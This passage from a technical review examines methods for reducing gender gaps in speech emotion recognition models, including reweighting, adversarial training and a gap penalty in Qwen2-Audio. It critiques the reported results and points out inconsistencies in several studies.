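The wide recall gaps after adversarial training are hard to explain. Using three adversaries instead of one made little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that emotions often occur together in their multi-label task, and that removing information about sex disrupts the links between them. That could explain a loss of accuracy, but not why one sex would lose far more than the other.

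The recall gaps may also be partly an error. On CREMA-D, the adversarially trained model had an F1 gap of 0.66 and a macro-F1 of 0.64. A model's F1 for an emotion over all clips lies between its scores for women and men. If both sexes counted equally, these figures would mean an F1 of 0.97 for one sex and 0.31 for the other, while the highest macro-F1 for any CREMA-D model in the study is 0.68. Unequal numbers of clips make a large gap easier to reach, but the figures are still hard to reconcile.

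#### Methods that do without gender labels

Corpora often lack gender tags, so five of the methods look for biased clips indirectly. Learning from failure trains two models at once. The first learns mainly from clips it already finds easy, on the assumption that easy patterns include shortcuts such as "male voice, therefore angry". The second gives each clip the weight

(first model's loss) / (first model's loss + second model's loss),

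which is large when the shortcut fails. Low-variance regularisation instead pulls the representations of clips with the same emotion together.

Methods that don't use gender labels did much less to narrow the gap. With WavLM, their smallest recall gaps were 0.18 on MSP-Podcast and 0.21 on CREMA-D, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for methods that use the labels. Lin and colleagues recommend low-variance regularisation when labels are missing, but with XLS-R it widened the recall gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.18 to 0.25.

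In their CREMA-D study, Lin, Chou and Lee estimated the groups from the audio. One version used a gender classifier, which was right on 94.4 percent of clips. Another sorted the clips into 16 clusters of similar voices without using sex. The table shows the recall gap, which was 0.278 without correction.

| Method | True gender labels | Labels from a classifier | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
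| Downsampling | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.201 |
| Reweighting | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.237 |
| Worst-group training | 0.199 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Worst-group, adjusted for size | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.223 |

Downsampling and reweighting shrank the gap more when the groups matched the speakers' sex more closely. This is good evidence that the link between sex and emotion in the training labels caused the extra gap, because a general benefit of discarding or reweighting clips would not depend on who was in each group.

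Small labelling errors matter because there are so many more angry men than angry women. If the classifier is equally accurate for both sexes, it labels about 13 of the 240 angry men as women and correctly labels 11 of the 12 angry women. More than half of the "angry women" who receive extra weight are then men.

A model that guessed at random had a recall gap of 0.06 in the same test, although its macro-F1 was only 0.36. The 0.094 gap with downsampling is therefore not far from what random guessing produces on these clips.

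Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CO-VADA*, add new clips instead of reweighting old ones. They train a classifier briefly and use it to split each emotion's clips into an easy half and a hard half. Voice-conversion software then gives each easy clip the voice of a speaker from the hard half, while trying to preserve the emotion. In a test on CREMA-D with the same 1:20 skew, the method balanced macro-F1 and gaps best among seven debiasing methods, none of which used gender labels.

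The added clips correct only a little of the skew. Even if all 12 angry women were in the hard half, they would make up less than a tenth of the voices available for conversion. Women's share of angry clips would rise from about 5 percent to 7 percent, counting each clip by its main emotion. Some of the improvement may come from greater variety of voices.

#### Curing a skew that the researchers added

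In all these speech experiments, the researchers created the 1:20 skew themselves, so they knew a cause of the gap before they corrected it. Success shows that reweighting can undo label skew, but not how much of an ordinary model's gap comes from such skew.

Natural skew is much weaker than the skew added to the training set. In the *EMO-Debias* test set from MSP-Podcast, anger is the main emotion in 15 percent of both women's and men's clips. The added skew sometimes runs opposite to the natural one. The altered training set has 20 happy men for every happy woman, but women have the larger share of happy clips in the test set. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conditions might not reflect real data, and they do not report what reweighting does to the unaltered training set.

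### A penalty on the gap in a speech language model

Pang and colleagues corrected the gap itself in Qwen2-Audio, without first identifying a cause. They fine-tuned it on the English, Japanese and German dialogue of MELD-ST with a method called ERM-MinMaxGAP. For each language ℓ, they compute the average training loss for female and male speakers and take the difference:

Δ(ℓ) = |L(ℓ, women) − L(ℓ, men)|.

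The objective adds the square of the largest difference to the ordinary loss:

L = L(ordinary) + λ × (max over ℓ of Δ(ℓ))².

Using the largest gap among the three languages keeps an average from hiding a wide gap in one of them. The weight λ starts at zero. After each check on a development set, the program adds 0.5 × (gap − 0.02) to λ and keeps it between 0 and 10, so λ grows only while the gap exceeds the 0.02 tolerance.

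The table compares this adaptive weight with fixed ones. The average gap is taken over the same four measures as in the earlier MELD-ST comparison. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Weight λ | Weighted F1, speech | Recall gap, speech | Average gap, speech | Weighted F1, with transcript | Average gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 47.50 | 11.28 | 4.97 | 56.13 | 3.42 |
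| 1 | 32.71 | 3.31 | 3.74 | 47.61 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 30.97 | 3.83 | 2.76 | 35.50 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 29.67 | 3.87 | 2.47 | 30.87 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 51.38 | 6.38 | 4.34 | 57.68 | 3.53 |

A fixed penalty weight of 10 halved the average gap on speech, to 2.47 points, but cut weighted F1 to 29.67, below Qwen2-Audio's 34.89 before any fine-tuning. The model can reduce the penalty by performing equally badly on both sexes, and it seems to have done roughly that with the large fixed weight.

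The adaptive weight kept the score high, at 51.38, but barely changed the average gap. On speech, the average gap was 0.6 points smaller than with plain fine-tuning. The recall gap almost halved, but the gaps in false positives, weighted F1 and accuracy all grew. With a transcript, the average gap was slightly larger than without the penalty, although Pang and colleagues write that their method reduced the disparity in both settings. The reductions of 0.1 and 1.4 points in their abstract are relative to GPT-4o-mini-audio, a different system.

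The adaptive weight, λ, may have stayed small. If the measured gap were 0.1 and the program checked it once in each of the 20 training epochs, λ would end at 0.8. Even a fixed weight of 1 lowered weighted F1 on speech by 15 points, perhaps because it applied from the first step, before the model had learned the task.

The results come from a single random seed. The paper also reports speech-only figures that are identical to two decimal places whether the penalty is Δ or Δ². Two different objectives are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so one row is probably a copying error.

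### Corrections that weaken in another language

A correction that removes a cause should keep working on new speakers. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee tested this on models transferred from the English MSP-Podcast corpus to the Mandarin BIIC-Podcast corpus, without adding any skew.

They first combined the phonetic-anchoring model with a form of reweighting, using weights from the English data only. They then tried "combined fairness adaptation", which uses gender labels from both corpora. It adds an adversary trained to identify sex in either language, and a term that pulls clips of the same sex together and pushes women's and men's clips apart.

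The table shows their scores averaged over neutral speech, happiness, anger and sadness. Zero is ideal on both measures. Reweighting appears twice because the paper gives two sets of results for it.

| Correction | Parity, English | Parity, Mandarin | Equalized odds, English | Equalized odds, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Reweighting, first set | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
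| Reweighting, second set | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Adversary on both corpora | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Combined adaptation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Reweighting cut the equalized-odds score by about 40 percent in English but by less than 20 percent in Mandarin. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that fairness on the English corpus does not carry over to the Mandarin one. That is a little too strong, because the Mandarin parity score fell by about a third. Still, the remaining gaps in Mandarin were about twice those in English.

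Combined adaptation brought the Mandarin scores close to the English ones. Unweighted average recall fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the emotion. This drop is uncertain because the overall recalls in that comparison are higher than the separate figures for women and for men. Upadhyay and colleagues say only that the overall figure is not an average of the two.

The two sets of results for reweighting are a more serious problem. Both describe the same model on the same test sets, and Upadhyay and colleagues report averages over ten runs. Yet the gender gap on Mandarin speech has the opposite sign for three of the four emotions. These are the gaps in unweighted average recall, women minus men, in points:

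| Emotion | Reweighting, first set | Reweighting, second set | Combined adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −8.2 | +9.4 | −2.5 |
| Happiness | +10.5 | +5.3 | +3.3 |
| Anger | +8.5 | −7.6 | +2.0 |
| Sadness | +10.4 | −8.8 | −3.0 |

Either one set is wrong or the direction of the gap changes from one group of ten runs to the next. If the direction changes, a method's apparent success on one emotion could be due to chance. The advantage of combined adaptation is more credible because it holds against both sets and for all four emotions on equalized odds.

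### Implications for each proposed cause

*Is It Still Fair?* found that reweighting helped in English on MSP-Podcast, a corpus with its natural mix of emotions. This partly answers the objection about added skew and suggests that ordinary label skew contributes to unequal error rates in that corpus. Label skew cannot fully explain the Mandarin gap, however, because a correction based on English labels left most of that gap in place.

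None of these experiments isolated head-count imbalance by changing the number of women and men while keeping each gender's mix of emotions fixed. The best clue is the difference between the two corpora in *EMO-Debias*. On CREMA-D, reweighting left a recall gap of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for balanced data. A weight of 30 on each of two sad men gives them about as much influence as 58 sad women, but the network still has only two examples of sad men to learn from. Too few examples of a group can therefore keep a gap open even after reweighting corrects the skew.

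Chen and Joo found that methods aimed at a dataset's composition only partly reduced the bias in their expression models, and that their own correction, based on action units, reduced it more. This supports annotation bias as a separate cause, to the extent that their action unit measurements are reliable.

For speech, Chien and Lee corrected for the raters' sex, which is a separate issue from bias between female and male speakers. The average parity gap between male and female raters' groups fell from 0.45 to 0.25 with either the adversary or the distance penalty alone, and to 0.24 with both. Either part alone therefore achieved nearly the full reduction, although Chien and Lee conclude that both are necessary. Over all clips, F1 for neutral speech fell from 77.7 to 68.8.

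**Model design and pre-training.** After the training data were balanced, WavLM and XLS-R left nearly the same recall gaps on MSP-Podcast, 0.08 and 0.07 with reweighting and 0.09 and 0.10 with downsampling. If a frozen encoder caused much of the gap, different encoders should leave different gaps, so the choice between these two seems to matter little here. They could still share a bias.

Experiments that remove information about sex are harder to interpret. On RAF-DB, Xu and colleagues narrowed an already small gap about equally by giving a network the person's sex and by hiding it. Even if these results were not due to chance, neither shows what the original network did wrong. In combined adaptation, adding a term that separates women's clips from men's improved on the adversary alone, so hiding the speaker's sex is evidently not the only way to make errors more even.

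Any gap that remains after the data are balanced could come from the way particular people express emotion. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026) describes a two-stage correction for speech, first for the gender gap and then for inconsistent treatment of similar clips. Most clips benefited, but a small group stayed hard to classify fairly. Those clips had extreme or unusual emotion ratings and highly variable sound, and a disproportionate share came from a few individuals. A gap that depends on a few speakers will change when the speakers change, and corrections based on male or female labels can't reliably remove it.
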